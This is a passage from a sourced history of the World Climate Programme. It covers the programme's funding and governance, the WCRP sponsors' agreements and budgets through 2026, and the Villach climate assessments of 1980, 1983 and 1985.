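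WMO's budget depended on members paying their contributions. In 1979 one major member was temporarily restricted from paying, which left WMO seriously short of cash. WMO's Congress increased the organisation's reserve fund from $2 million to $2.5 million and allowed the Secretary-General to borrow.

### UNEP's share and national spending

The size of UNEP's contribution to the impact component is unknown. Katayama says that WMO welcomed UNEP's offer of funds, but he gives no sum. The review of agency budgets does not cover UNEP, which was a programme within the United Nations and not a specialised agency. This gap makes the World Climate Programme's finances hard to judge, because UNEP was supposed to be the main funder of one of its four components.

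WMO's climate line and UNEP's offer were for the international side of the programme, much of which consisted of planning and coordinating studies. Governments paid for most of the research through their own weather services, universities and laboratories. There is no reliable total for this national spending, but it must have been far larger than the international funds. The European proposal alone allowed for an average of 1.6 million units of account a year, to cover only part of the cost of extra projects in a handful of countries. Even if each unit is counted as only a dollar, that is more than twice WMO's climate line for 1980. Governments could also contribute in kind, as they had by sending ships and aircraft to GARP's Atlantic experiment.

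A small central budget could therefore have a large effect if it persuaded governments to spend their own money on a common plan, but only where they already had relevant work to fund. A weather service could add climate records to its existing duties fairly cheaply. A country with no specialists in the social effects of climate would have had to start that work from nothing, and an international plan without much money gave it little help.

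### Was the programme too loose and too poor?

A critic could say that the World Climate Programme was four programmes under one name, with a liaison office between them and too little money. The structure supports much of this, since three different arrangements governed the four components, the partners answered to different bodies, and Congress had declined to give anyone authority over them.

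Later decisions also suggest that the original office was not enough. In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for more resources for the programme's research and monitoring. In 1991 Congress set up a broadly based coordinating committee for the whole programme, similar to what the 1979 Congress had considered premature.

Zillman judges the early years favourably, saying that international and national work within all four components "proceeded vigorously through the early 1980s". He gives no figures for what each component achieved, and as a former president of WMO he was not a neutral observer. His criticisms of the later period deserve more weight, because he had no obvious motive to exaggerate WMO's failures. The most serious concerns the intergovernmental meeting of April 1993, which was supposed to find a way to pay for a larger programme and a new system of climate observations. Its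 360 delegates endorsed a wide-ranging "Climate Agenda", but the meeting failed to raise the additional resources.

This is good evidence that the programme was short of money in the 1990s, but weaker evidence about 1980, when the programme was smaller and governments had promised less. The charge of loose coordination fits the early period better, because it follows from what Congress decided in 1979.

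The programme's loose structure probably did the least harm to the research and data components, which could rely on institutions that already worked. The impact component had no such support, so it had the most to lose. But a tighter structure would have required every partner's agreement, and negotiating it might have delayed all four components. WMO and ICSU had taken about six years to agree on GARP, even though they were the only two partners.

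### After 1991

The 1991 Congress kept the four components but widened what they covered. According to WMO, the data component became the World Climate Data and Monitoring Programme, and applications became the World Climate Applications and Services Programme. UNEP's component became the World Climate Impact Assessment and Response Strategies Programme, a title that now included responses to climate change as well as climate impacts. The research programme kept its name, and UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission joined WMO and ICSU as a sponsor of it in 1993.

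Congress also gave a formal role to the Global Climate Observing System, which the Second World Climate Conference had recommended the year before. Its designers drew on the parts of existing weather, ocean and land networks that were useful for climate rather than planning a separate set of instruments. Zillman considers it seriously under-resourced in both rich and poor countries.

In 1995 Congress approved another coordinating body, a committee of agencies for the Climate Agenda, which oversaw the programme and related activities for the rest of the decade. Detailed funding proposals were largely on hold while governments and agencies discussed how to coordinate the work and whether to hold a third World Climate Conference. Some countries strongly opposed the conference when Congress considered it in 2003, and it did not take place until 2009.

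The original four-part structure ended in 2011. UNEP asked for the formal closure of the impact component, which it wanted to replace with its own new research programme on vulnerability and adaptation, and Congress agreed. WMO then rebuilt the World Climate Programme around three parts: the observing system, the research programme, and a World Climate Services Programme that absorbed the old data and applications work.

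It is unclear whether a 2023 review of WMO's programmes ended the World Climate Programme as a separate programme. WMO's history of the programme stops with the changes of 2011 and records no closure. The research component, at least, still exists under its own name. According to WMO's *World Climate Research Programme (WCRP)*, its sponsors are WMO, the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission and, in ICSU's place, the International Science Council.

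## How WMO and ICSU shared control of climate research

WMO and ICSU ran the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) under a written agreement that took effect on 1 January 1980. WMO needed ICSU's independent scientists, and ICSU needed the observing stations of WMO's members. They agreed to leave the science to a committee they would appoint jointly and to house the staff at WMO.

According to AIP, the new programme took over GARP's organisation, along with administrative support from WMO. The scientists could therefore start planning experiments without first negotiating how to work together.

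### From two sponsors to three

UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission (IOC), through which governments cooperate on ocean research, became a sponsor in January 1993. When it joined, the sponsors replaced the 1980 agreement with WCRP's *Agreement Between the World Meteorological Organization, the International Council of Scientific Unions* (1993). In the preamble, they called the earlier agreement "an effective institutional arrangement", so they probably kept its main features, though some of the detailed rules may date only from 1993.

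The clearest difference concerns the oceans. Under the original agreement, IOC was not a sponsor, and a separate Joint Committee on Climatic Changes and the Ocean, which IOC had set up with ICSU's committee on ocean research, planned the ocean research. IOC's *Principles Governing Co-operation Between Unesco and the International Council of Scientific Unions* (1983) divided each ocean project into a planning phase and an implementation phase. The joint committee had "authority and freedom of action" in the planning phase, when it chose experts, held meetings and wrote recommendations. IOC took over where governments had to act together, for example to arrange logistics or raise enough money. The committee's secretary answered to its chairman on science and to the secretary of IOC on matters involving governments.

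When IOC joined the main programme, the sponsors enlarged its Joint Scientific Committee to 18 members, six of them oceanographers. The commission wanted to help direct the research in ways that would most benefit its member states (IOC, 2005).

### The committee and its staff

The 1993 agreement makes the Joint Scientific Committee responsible for the programme's scientific goals. The committee decides what the programme covers, sets priorities and reviews progress. It can also create working groups within its budget.

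The sponsors choose members for their scientific knowledge and "breadth of vision", and no government has a seat of its own. Each sponsor proposes candidates, and all three must agree on the final list. If they can't agree, the existing members stay for another year while the sponsors try again, so a disagreement wouldn't stop the research. WMO could therefore block a candidate, but it could not fill the committee with heads of weather services against ICSU's wishes. Members serve four years, and the sponsors can then extend their terms two years at a time.

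The committee elects its own officers and must meet at least once a year. Each sponsor may send one or two observers at its own expense. The chairman acts for the committee between meetings and sends the sponsors a report every year.

A Joint Planning Staff at WMO's headquarters drafts plans, organises the working groups and checks whether countries are carrying out the projects. All the sponsors must agree on its director, who answers to the committee's chairman on scientific matters and to WMO's Secretary-General on money and administration. If the committee wanted a new panel on sea ice, for example, it could create one and choose the members. The director would arrange its meetings, and the Secretary-General would authorise the travel.

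### The Joint Climate Research Fund

The sponsors pay into a common account, the Joint Climate Research Fund. The committee drafts a two-year budget, and each sponsor's governing body votes on it. If the governing bodies approve different amounts, the lowest applies to all sponsors, though any sponsor may add more on its own.

WMO's Secretary-General controls payments from the fund, but these must follow the committee's recommendations. WMO normally pays for office services from its regular budget. Money left over at the end of two years stays in the fund. Outside donors may contribute if their purposes fit those of the sponsors.

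Under the agreement, the sponsors were normally to contribute equal amounts, but in practice they did not. For 2004–05, WMO authorised 3.94 million Swiss francs, or about $3 million. It expected $600,000 from ICSU and $500,000 from IOC, so its own share was 73 per cent. IOC had agreed in 1993 to pay $200,000 a year and later raised this to $250,000, but by 2005 it had been falling short for several years. Its recent payments had come from a voluntary American contribution, which IOC could no longer spend freely.

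The total budget for those two years was about $4.1 million. Staff costs made up 61 per cent of it, although the planning staff filled only 7.6 full-time posts. About a third, some $1.3 million, went to modelling, the main research projects and cooperation with related programmes.

Although the arrangement was joint, WMO had more control over its administration. It held the money, housed the staff and normally employed the director, and its Secretary-General could settle doubts about the financial rules after consulting the other sponsors. These powers did not give WMO the right to choose the research topics. ICSU had an equal say in who sat on the committee, though it contributed only 15 per cent of the fund in 2004–05.

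### How the programme got research done

The fund paid for little of the research. Under the 1993 agreement, national institutions carry out the research and the programme coordinates and strengthens their work. When the committee met in Tokyo in March 2000, it repeated that its job was "certainly not to manage and organize all climate science", according to WCRP's report of the session. It wanted to deal only with projects that needed or benefited from the involvement of several countries. At the time, the fund could provide about 1.43 million francs a year for the programme's activities, slightly less than in the late 1990s. The committee complained of severe shortages of money and staff, and asked members to seek national funding for their own attendance at meetings.

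According to AIP, scientists got around this by meeting in panels and workshops to agree which topics deserved the most attention over the next five or ten years, and who would study what. They then asked their own governments for money, using the international plan to support the request. A government that agreed to pay for one part could expect to see the results of the others.

Between 1990 and 1999, institutes from Germany, Australia and Norway placed 51 sonar instruments under the Antarctic sea ice to measure its thickness for the programme. Twelve moorings were lost, mostly to icebergs, and only 17 of the 31 instruments recovered by early 2000 had produced good data. The committee could plan such a network and review its results, but it depended on national institutes being willing to keep sending expeditions.

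Governments also got useful services from research that independent scientists had planned. From 1985 to 1994, scientists in a project on the tropical oceans and the atmosphere worked out the physical basis for predicting El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. IOC credits the project with a breakthrough in seasonal forecasts. A line of moored buoys in the Pacific grew out of the project and kept supplying data after it ended.

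### The cloud project

Clouds cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping heat, so a model's estimate of future warming depends partly on how it represents them. This was one reason some experts in Geneva in 1979 had distrusted the models. To test a model's clouds, scientists needed to know where real clouds were, how much of the sky they covered and how they changed, over the whole planet and for years at a time.

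Weather satellites were already photographing clouds, but they belonged to different countries. AIP counts seven in the system that served GARP and the World Weather Watch: four American, one Soviet, one European and one Japanese. Their owners wanted the pictures mainly for forecasts. Forecasters can discard pictures after a few days, and small differences in how satellites measure brightness matter little to them. For a climate record, scientists have to keep the data and make sure that changes in the measurements reflect changes in the clouds rather than in the instruments.

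WCRP set up the International Satellite Cloud Climatology Project so that scientists could study the world's clouds from one collection of data without having to approach each satellite's owner. The programme supplied the common plan, and the raw data came from several nations' satellites. Government and university groups processed the data, and a US government agency managed the central archive of results.

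This division of labour spared the programme the cost of launching satellites or building its own archive, but it left the committee dependent on decisions made elsewhere. If a space agency had let a satellite lapse, the fund could not have paid for another. The problem remains. In 2026 scientists from WCRP's project on energy and water shared a letter with the space agencies about their worries over gaps in satellite measurements of radiation and rainfall.

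Despite better records of clouds, the programme's modelling group still considered their response to warming one of the main uncertainties in climate projections in March 2000. Another of the programme's panels was starting a more thorough study of the question.

### What the programme contributed to Villach

The research programme was less than six years old when scientists met at Villach in 1985. Its project on the tropical oceans began only that year, so its own experiments probably contributed little to the meeting's conclusions. Its indirect contribution was likely larger. The scientists relied partly on climate models that national laboratories had built and on records of rising global temperature, for which weather services had collected most of the measurements. GARP and its successor helped these groups share data and plan work together, which must have made it easier for scientists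 from different countries to judge one another's results.

They also got to know one another. Bert Bolin, who wrote the report of the 1985 meeting, had spent years persuading scientists from different countries and fields to cooperate in GARP. It is hard to say how much these acquaintances mattered, since many of them would have met anyway through universities, journals and other conferences.

The programme covered only part of the subject. AIP argues that WCRP was preoccupied with meteorology because the heads of weather services supervised it through WMO. Scientists who wanted to connect the physics of climate with chemistry and biology found this too narrow, and from about 1983 they developed a separate International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme under ICSU. WMO's supervision can't be the whole explanation, because ICSU helped choose the members of the committee. GARP's legacy may have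 mattered as much, since the new programme began with GARP's methods and climate work. Some of the evidence that impressed people at Villach, such as the warming effect of methane and other gases, depended heavily on chemistry. They also had an assessment of the likely effects of warming by ICSU's environmental committee, SCOPE.

WCRP's committee had no mandate to advise governments on policy, such as what to do about emissions. Under the 1993 agreement, its tasks are to plan the research, report on progress to the sponsors and help scientists and agencies exchange information. There is no sign that the 1980 agreement gave it a broader role. The committee could have told WMO and ICSU that the models pointed to serious warming, but it would have had little authority to propose a treaty.

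This restriction probably helped the research. International scientific bodies generally avoided statements that might seem partisan, because they needed cooperation from people and governments who disagreed about politics. A committee that campaigned for limits on fossil fuels might have found it harder to get data from countries that opposed such limits. But scientists who wanted to discuss policy had to do so elsewhere, and at Villach they could speak as individuals.

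Research and assessment remained separate jobs after the IPCC took on assessment, although many of the same people did both. In 2000 the committee praised the IPCC's reports but complained that writing them left climate scientists with too little time for research.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The 1993 agreement was still the only agreement between sponsors on WCRP's list of governance documents in January 2026. The programme's funding has changed much more. The International Science Council, ICSU's successor, does not fund the programme directly, as its secretariat explained at the committee's May 2025 session in Paris (WCRP, 2025). By then, a US grant had become the largest expected source of income, and the programme was likely to lose it. WMO and UNESCO were also cutting their budgets as a precaution, UNESCO by 30 per cent.

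WCRP's *Financial Landscape And Opportunities*, a presentation to that session, gave two forecasts for 2026:

| Source of income, 2026 | Best case (Swiss francs) | Worst case (Swiss francs) |
|---|---|---|
| WMO | 320,000 | 208,000 |
| IOC | 23,000 | 23,000 |
| Voluntary contributions from countries | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| US Global Change Research Program | 457,000 | 0 |
| Total | 950,000 | 381,000 |

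Even in the best case, IOC would pay about a tenth of the $250,000 a year it had once promised. The finance committee planned for the worst case. Its draft budget for 2026 came to 564,000 francs, with 163,000 from the programme's reserve and 20,000 from WMO for a group that tests weather and climate models. In 2004–05 the fund had budgeted an average of just over 1 million francs a year for everything except regular staff. The 2026 budget also seems to exclude regular salaries, so planned spending on meetings and projects appears to have fallen by nearly half before inflation.

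The research groups had asked for 1.24 million francs, and the programme could afford about 38 per cent of that. Most of its main projects were to receive 40,000 or 45,000 francs each, enough for some travel and a few meetings. The committee moved its 2026 session online and cut nearly all of the secretariat's travel.

By that session, in April 2026, the US grant had gone and WMO had reduced its contribution, according to WCRP (2026). The reserve was helping to pay for 2026 but could not do as much in 2027. However, it was about 260,000 francs larger than the cautious estimate, and this, with some extra income from New Zealand, let the committee give the research groups more for 2027.

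Staffing is harder to measure because the 2026 plan doesn't give the number of permanent posts in the secretariat, which still works from WMO's headquarters. The plan budgets for temporary help with the website but not for interns, training or new equipment. WMO has been cutting staff, according to Health Policy Watch's *WMO Calls for Countries to Ramp Up Early Warning Systems*. The larger projects have their own offices, which rely on outside hosts and donors. NASA and the European Space Agency were to jointly support the energy and water project's office, while the project on oceans and climate reported that a lack of money was affecting its staffing.

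The committee decided to set up a fundraising team and has begun talks with the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds research. It is also seeking money from companies and the financial sector. Any such donor must first pass WMO's checks for reputational risk. Many of the scientists find these checks too onerous, and the secretariat has agreed to ask WMO for a simpler procedure.

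## UNEP's impact programme and the Villach meetings of 1980 and 1983

WMO had a reason besides UNEP's offer of money to ask UNEP to lead the study of climate impacts. According to WMO, agencies led the parts of the World Climate Programme that matched their primary mandates. A weather service could report that a district had received half its usual rain, but it was unlikely to employ anyone who could work out how several such years would affect the district's farms and forests.

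UNEP did most of its work through other organisations. Its executive director, Mostafa Tolba, explained this in May 1981 to the Governing Council, the body of governments that oversees UNEP. According to the United Nations record of the session, he said UNEP coordinated the environmental work of other UN agencies and influenced them with ideas and "catalytic money from the Environment Fund". It carried out its own projects when the Council specifically asked for them.

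UNEP handled climate impacts in much the same way. It supported research at IIASA and at the International Meteorological Institute in Stockholm, where Bert Bolin worked. UNEP was based in Nairobi, but its representative at Villach in 1983, C. C. Wallen, gave WMO's Geneva office as his address.

Tolba also had the Governing Council's authority to take up carbon dioxide. UNEP's *Related Activities to the Work of the Coordinating Committee* (1986) records that the Council chose two atmospheric problems, the risk to the ozone layer and climate change, for study under a sub-programme called Outer Limits. UNEP treated them separately at first. Its ozone committee first met in 1977 and regularly assessed countries' research.

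So when Tolba wanted a meeting on carbon dioxide, he could cite the Council's choice of subject and UNEP's place in the World Climate Programme, and he didn't need governments to approve the subject again each time. AIP says that all three sponsors backed the Villach meetings but Tolba gave them particular impetus.

At the 1981 session, some delegations complained that the draft environment plan for the UN system put too much weight on surveys, data and monitoring, and asked for more practical help to countries. Others defended this assessment work as something UNEP was unusually well placed to do.

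### The first assessment, November 1980

WMO, ICSU and UNEP held their first joint meeting on carbon dioxide at Villach in November 1980, with Bolin in the chair. Unlike the World Climate Conference, it dealt with only one subject. The three organizations wanted a careful scientific assessment that would guide their own future work and help them advise nations.

According to Franz, the experts reviewed the observed rise in carbon dioxide, its man-made sources and the role of plants and soils. They also reviewed the carbon cycle, which determines how much of the gas stays in the air, and used it to predict future concentrations. Further reviews covered the resulting change in climate, its effects on ice and ecosystems, and the economic and social consequences.

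Each of these steps depended on the one before. If the experts had the carbon cycle wrong, they would use the wrong carbon dioxide concentration to estimate warming, and the error would carry through to their estimates of the effects on crops and coastlines. This was a worry in 1980 because the carbon accounts presented in Geneva the year before had not balanced.

The experts concluded that serious impacts were probable enough to require an international commitment to cooperative research, aimed at reducing the uncertainties and finding out how large the problem was and how soon it would arrive. They also considered whether the world needed a plan for managing carbon dioxide, but decided that the science was still too uncertain for one.

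The Villach statement was slightly firmer than the Geneva Declaration, because the experts gave the likelihood of harm as their reason for asking governments to commit themselves. But they asked for much the same thing as the Declaration, which was more research. WMO (1981) published their 29-page report as the third in the World Climate Programme's series.

### A date for the next assessment

The three sponsors agreed to carry out another assessment, due in 1985. The experts in Geneva had put off a conference of ministers without setting a date to reconsider it. After Villach, however, anyone who thought a plan for carbon dioxide was premature knew roughly when the sponsors would review the evidence again.

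UNEP says that it encouraged and supported a broad research programme in response to the 1980 recommendations, through its projects at IIASA and in Stockholm. The project to write the new assessment came out of a meeting between Tolba and Bolin in Stockholm in June 1982. Franz dates the start of work at Bolin's institute to the same year. UNEP was the main funder, and SCOPE eventually published the assessment.

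The experts who met in 1985 would therefore have a long scientific report that a small group had spent about three years preparing. A week-long meeting could hardly have produced one. Bolin's group also had a definite audience for the report from the start, since the sponsors had already promised to hold the assessment.

### Biologists and climate modellers, September 1983

The sponsors returned to Villach from 19 to 23 September 1983 for a study conference on the sensitivity of ecosystems and society to climate change. Scientists from 17 countries took part. Parry and Carter (1984), in *Assessing the Impact of Climatic Change in Cold Regions*, call UNEP the "prime sponsor". The Austrian government, UNESCO, IIASA and the World Resources Institute, an American environmental organisation founded the year before, also supported the conference.

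The organisers wanted biologists to plan their research around what climate models could predict, and modellers to find out which features of climate mattered most to plants and farms. Participants first heard about recent progress in the models, then divided into two workshops, one on cold regions and one on dry regions.

The cold-regions workshop included people from an agricultural research body in The Hague and an agrarian university in Lima, as well as the ecologist C. S. Holling of IIASA. UNEP's subject also brought in officials from the Austrian and Dutch environment ministries, who attended as observers. AIP's description of the Villach series as meetings for meteorologists is therefore too narrow for this workshop.

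The two groups worked on very different scales. Climate models resolved features of about 500 kilometres at best, while a farmer needed to know about one valley. A figure for average yearly warming also helped little in cold regions, where crops depend heavily on when the frosts end and how long the growing season lasts. Parry and Carter saw two basic weaknesses in any forecast of impacts, which were that scientists did not know exactly how sensitive crops and ecosystems were to the existing climate and did not know how the climate would change.

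To try to get around this, the workshop's members concentrated on margins, such as the upper limit of farming on a hillside, where they expected the effects of a small change in climate to appear first. They also looked at past warm and cold periods, for which they could use measurements instead of a model.

One of their examples came from southern Scotland. Martin Parry, a geographer who chaired the workshop, worked out how much warmth a variety of oats needed over a season to ripen. Using temperature records going back to 1659, he and Timothy Carter then calculated how high up the hills the crop would have ripened each year. Single harvest failures would have been three times as frequent in a cool half-century, 1661–1710, as in a warm one, 1931–80, and failures in consecutive years eight times as frequent. The zone where oats were a risky crop moved about 85 metres uphill between the two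 periods, and a shift of that size could affect more than a million hectares.

These failures were hypothetical, since Parry and Carter calculated them from temperatures rather than harvest records. But the exercise showed how a modest change in average temperature could greatly alter a farmer's risk. The workshop thought that describing long-term change through the risk of bad harvests was a good way to present it to governments, which worried mainly about droughts, floods and cold spells.

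Other results would have been harder to use as a warning. Páll Bergthórsson of the Icelandic Meteorological Office estimated that in a warmer Iceland hay yields would rise by about 11 per cent and the land could carry up to 27 per cent more livestock. A crop model for lowland England predicted that higher temperatures would reduce the growth of fully irrigated wheat, but that extra carbon dioxide, which helps plants grow, could well make up the loss. The workshop expected substantial changes in northern farming and ecosystems if carbon dioxide doubled, though it noted that most of the experiments behind this were preliminary and unverified.

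Cold regions were a convenient place to develop such methods because many of them lay in rich countries with long records. But Parry and Carter considered farmers in the north less vulnerable to starvation than those in semi-arid Africa and South Asia, where harvests varied most from year to year. The workshop on dry regions dealt with this greater vulnerability.

UNEP and IIASA had planned the cold-regions discussions as the first part of a two-year research project under the impact programme. The project followed up several of the workshop's recommendations, with case studies in places including Iceland, Finland, the Alps and the high Andes. It also covered dry areas of India, Brazil and the southern Soviet Union. *The Sensitivity of Natural Ecosystems and Agriculture to Climatic Change* (Parry, 1985) collected papers from the conference in a special issue of the journal *Climatic Change*.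 The conference's general report, WMO's *Report of the Study Conference on Sensitivity of Ecosystems and Society* (1984), is number 83 in the series in which the 1980 report was number 3. If the numbering is complete, the World Climate Programme issued about 80 reports in between.

### The 1980 figures, three years on

The 1983 report also checked the main findings of 1980. Franz says that its introduction drew on papers by Bolin, Lawrence Gates, Michael MacCracken and Tom Wigley of the Climatic Research Unit in East Anglia.

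Scientists now thought that the air had held less carbon dioxide before industrialisation than they had previously believed, so they raised their estimate of the increase since then to 22 to 31 per cent. Their forecast for 2025 was still about 440 parts per million, give or take 10, compared with 343 in 1984. That would be roughly 70 per cent above the new pre-industrial estimate, with a margin of 20 percentage points either way. Their estimates of past emissions from fuel and forest clearance had hardly changed.

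In the models, the Earth's surface still warmed by 1.5 to 4 °C if carbon dioxide doubled. According to the report, the true range might be wider because the models left out several feedbacks, processes set off by warming that could strengthen or weaken it. Franz gives 4.5 °C as the top of the 1980 range, so the upper figure may have changed slightly, but she sees very little change in the main findings.

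This result was useful because nobody could tell in 1980 whether the estimates would last, and by 1983 they had survived tests with a growing number of climate models. The sponsors could see this easily because they had their own earlier assessment for comparison. The 1985 assessment made the same kind of comparison and found that carbon dioxide might rise somewhat more slowly than the 1980 meeting had suggested.

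The 1983 meeting did not confirm the 1980 findings wholly independently, however, because Bolin had chaired the first meeting and helped to review its findings at the second. Modellers who shared assumptions about clouds or oceans could also have repeated one another's mistakes, which is presumably why the report warned about missing feedbacks.

The overlap in people also had advantages. Bo Döös and Richard Warrick of the Stockholm institute attended the cold-regions workshop with Bolin, so three of the four editors of the 1985 assessment heard what biologists wanted from climate science while they still had two years to use it. ICSU's representative was Thomas Malone, who had helped to propose GARP in 1961 and would speak at Villach again in 1985. Peter Usher of UNEP, who also worked on the ozone negotiations, was there too. These people came to the next meeting already knowing one another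 and what they had settled.

### The same sponsors and cautious advice

The three organisations that sponsored the well-known 1985 meeting had sponsored two others in the previous five years. Neither meeting called for action to limit carbon dioxide. The experts at the 1980 meeting asked for research and thought a management plan was premature. The 1983 conference recommended further work on impacts.

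The 1983 result is weak evidence about sponsorship, because the conference met to study the sensitivity of ecosystems and farming, not to judge the whole case for global warming. Participants could have volunteered an opinion on fossil fuels, but nobody seems to have asked them for one.

The 1980 meeting is a better test. The sponsors wanted to be able to advise nations, the hosts were respected, and WMO and UNEP would pass the experts' findings to governments. Even so, the experts considered a plan for carbon dioxide and decided against it, recommending no more than they thought the evidence could support.

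The same three organisations sponsored the 1980 and 1985 meetings, but they may have been less eager for policy advice in 1980. Their stated purpose then was a scientific assessment, whereas in 1985 Tolba openly pressed the participants to discuss a shift away from fossil fuels.

But UNEP, at least, was willing to pursue treaties. In 1981, months after the first Villach meeting, it set up a group of legal and technical experts to draft a convention on the ozone layer, using scientific information from the committee it had run since 1977. Ozone was easier in one respect, since governments could start with a few industrial chemicals and did not have to change how the world produced its energy. UNEP could have attempted something similar for climate if its experts had supported it, but in 1980 they advised that the time was not right. Franz attributes the different advice of 1985 to changes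 in how scientists judged the uncertainties and in what they thought governments could agree on.

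## The Villach conference of 1985

WMO, ICSU and UNEP brought experts back to Villach from 9 to 15 October 1985. In 1980 the three bodies had asked for a scientific assessment of carbon dioxide, and this time they also wanted advice on what countries and international agencies should do. James Bruce, who ran Canada's weather service and chaired the conference, told the participants to agree on the state of the science and then base their recommendations on it.

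The participants spent only one day on technical presentations and debate because Bert Bolin's group in Stockholm had been working on the science since 1982. Bruce later told Franz that there was very little dissent and that people regarded the group's assessment as the best available.

### What the sponsors supplied

UNEP paid for most of the assessment. Franz lists the other funders as WMO, ICSU and its environmental committee SCOPE, the World Resources Institute, the Swedish Board for Energy Research, and the International Meteorological Institute in Stockholm, where the group worked. She does not say how much each gave. National groups, notably in the United States, had already published assessments. Bolin and his colleagues thought that an international problem needed an international assessment, which might later be the basis for a plan of action.

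The bodies that wanted policy advice had therefore helped to pay for the evidence, but there is little sign that the group exaggerated to please them. Although it allowed for somewhat greater warming than earlier assessors had, it also expected carbon dioxide to rise more slowly than the 1980 meeting had thought. A group trying to please its funders would have been unlikely to volunteer that slower rise.

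The three sponsors chose the 89 participants, who came from 29 countries, rich and poor, and from the sponsoring organisations. WMO and UNEP tended to pick government scientists or people who worked for governments under contract, while ICSU mostly picked academics. All attended in a personal capacity, and Bruce recalled that the organisers asked them to "shed their national policy perspectives".

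Participants attended in a personal capacity, so nobody could veto the text on behalf of a government, but people still brought opinions from work. Participants from the US Department of Energy thought the uncertainties were still too great and wanted a weaker statement. Franz interviewed several people who had been involved, and they disagreed about how openly the officials had expressed this view at Villach.

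The sponsors also told the participants what advice they hoped for. Mostafa Tolba of UNEP urged them to recommend an international committee to coordinate work on greenhouse gases, and to encourage debate about the costs and benefits of a radical shift away from fossil fuels. James Dooge, speaking for ICSU, hoped they would lay a foundation for national and international policies. Donald Smith of WMO asked only for a clear statement of current knowledge for policymakers and guidance on which research would reduce the uncertainties.

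One of the keynote papers was also about policy. William Clark's *On the Practical Implications of the Carbon Dioxide Question*, which the organisers had commissioned, discussed how to choose a strategy when nobody knew exactly how large the warming would be or when it would come.

### The assessment and the conference report

People often confuse the assessment with the conference report. WMO published the 78-page report in 1986 as *Report of the International Conference on the Assessment of the Role of Carbon Dioxide*. SCOPE published the assessment that year as a book, *The Greenhouse Effect, Climatic Change, and Ecosystems*. The International Science Council, for example, gives the assessment the report's title and names Bolin rather than Bruce as the conference's chairman. The two documents are easy to confuse because the participants relied heavily on the assessment, though they did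 not adopt all of its findings. Zillman notes that the assessment was still under way at the time of the conference.

| Subject | SCOPE assessment | Conference |
|---|---|---|
| When all greenhouse gases together could equal a doubling of carbon dioxide | Possibly in the third decade of the 21st century | As early as 2030 |
| Eventual warming from a doubling | 1.5–5.5 °C | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| Rise in sea level | 20–165 cm | 20–140 cm |
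| Cause of the warming already observed | Carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases | Consistent with these gases, but not rigorously proven |

Scientists compared climate models using a standard test, a doubling of carbon dioxide. They included other gases by expressing the warming each would cause as the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same effect. Carbon dioxide had risen from 315 parts per million in 1958 to 343 in 1984. A doubling meant reaching between 520 and 560, based on the estimates of the pre-industrial level that scientists had adopted in 1983.

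Bolin's group thought that carbon dioxide alone might reach that level by about 2050 if emissions grew fast, near the end of the 21st century if they followed a middle course, and only after 2100 if they stayed low. Together with methane, nitrous oxide, ozone and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, it could have an equivalent effect decades sooner. The temperatures in the table are those the Earth would reach after fully adjusting to the extra gases. The oceans take a long time to warm, so nobody was forecasting 4.5 °C for 2030.

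The two groups also differed on the importance of the other greenhouse gases. Bolin's group estimated that they caused about half as much warming as carbon dioxide. The conference said they were already almost as important as carbon dioxide, and Bolin later wrote that they had proved equally important. The difference may partly reflect the periods being compared, because the other gases were increasing quickly and their share of the warming was growing.

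On the other points in the table, the conference was at least as cautious as the assessment. American scientists had used the same upper limit of 4.5 °C in 1979, as had the first Villach meeting in 1980, and the participants may simply have preferred a figure with a longer history. They did say there was little doubt that a warming of this size would have profound effects on ecosystems, farming, water supplies and sea ice. But apart from their wording on the other gases, their bolder advice did not rest on bolder scientific claims than those of Bolin's group.

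### What the participants asked for

All Our Yesterdays' *Forty years ago today (Oct 15, 1985) a clear loud climate warning* (2025) reproduces the three general conclusions that opened the conference statement. The first concerned dams, irrigation schemes, coastal defences and energy systems, which people were designing on the assumption that past climate was a reliable guide to the future. The participants called this "no longer a good assumption" and urged scientists to improve their estimates of future climate so that planners could use them.

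Many observers credit Bruce with this point. An official from Alberta, Canada, had asked him whether the government was wasting money by rescuing farms from drought if the area was going to be dry from then on.

The second conclusion linked climate to acid rain and the ozone layer. Burning less coal and oil to reduce acid rain would also cut carbon dioxide emissions, and releasing fewer CFCs to protect the ozone layer would also slow warming. This made the case for action easier to accept, because a government that doubted the climate models might have another reason to adopt the same policies.

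According to the third conclusion, some warming now appeared inevitable, but its speed and size could depend heavily on what governments did about energy conservation, fossil fuels and emissions of some greenhouse gases.

The participants asked governments to take these findings into account in their policies, to tell the public more about greenhouse gases, and to support further monitoring and research. They also wanted scientists and policymakers to start examining alternative policies together. They asked UNEP, WMO and ICSU to:

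- set up a small task force on greenhouse gases;
- make sure that scientists periodically assessed the state of knowledge and its practical implications;
- encourage more research and action, both within countries and internationally;
- begin considering a global convention, if they thought one necessary.

The participants at Villach did not propose a limit on emissions, and they let the sponsors decide whether to pursue a convention. But their recommendations went well beyond those of 1979 and 1980, when experts had asked mainly for research, data and services.

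Some people thought the Villach statement went too far. Robert Cowen attacked it in *Scientists urge nations to plan now for icecap melt*, his column in The Christian Science Monitor of 12 November 1985. He argued that governments could not include climate change in their decisions when scientists could not say what the changes would be or how they would affect a particular place. He cited a US Department of Energy workshop from the year before. Its participants did not know whether the polar ice was growing or shrinking, and forecasts of sea level for the next century ranged from no significant change to a rise of several feet.

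Cowen exaggerated when he wrote that the scientists wanted governments to ignore the uncertainties, since one of their most urgent requests was for better estimates. But he was right that planners had little to work with. Bolin's group lacked data on how farms and forests at different latitudes would respond, and it considered the data on the other greenhouse gases inadequate for deciding how to limit them. An engineer would have learned from the statement not to trust old rainfall records, but not what to use instead.

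Even so, Cowen named the three sponsors, called the meeting authoritative, said the concerns of so many competent scientists deserved respect, and supported their call for fast-paced research. One column is weak evidence, but it suggests that well-known sponsors helped the statement get a hearing from people who disagreed with it.

### Had scientists reached a new consensus?

Many accounts attribute the new advice to a new scientific consensus. According to a literature overview published by Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, Villach produced the first scientific consensus on global warming. Peter Usher of UNEP told Franz that by the mid-1980s "the science was solid".

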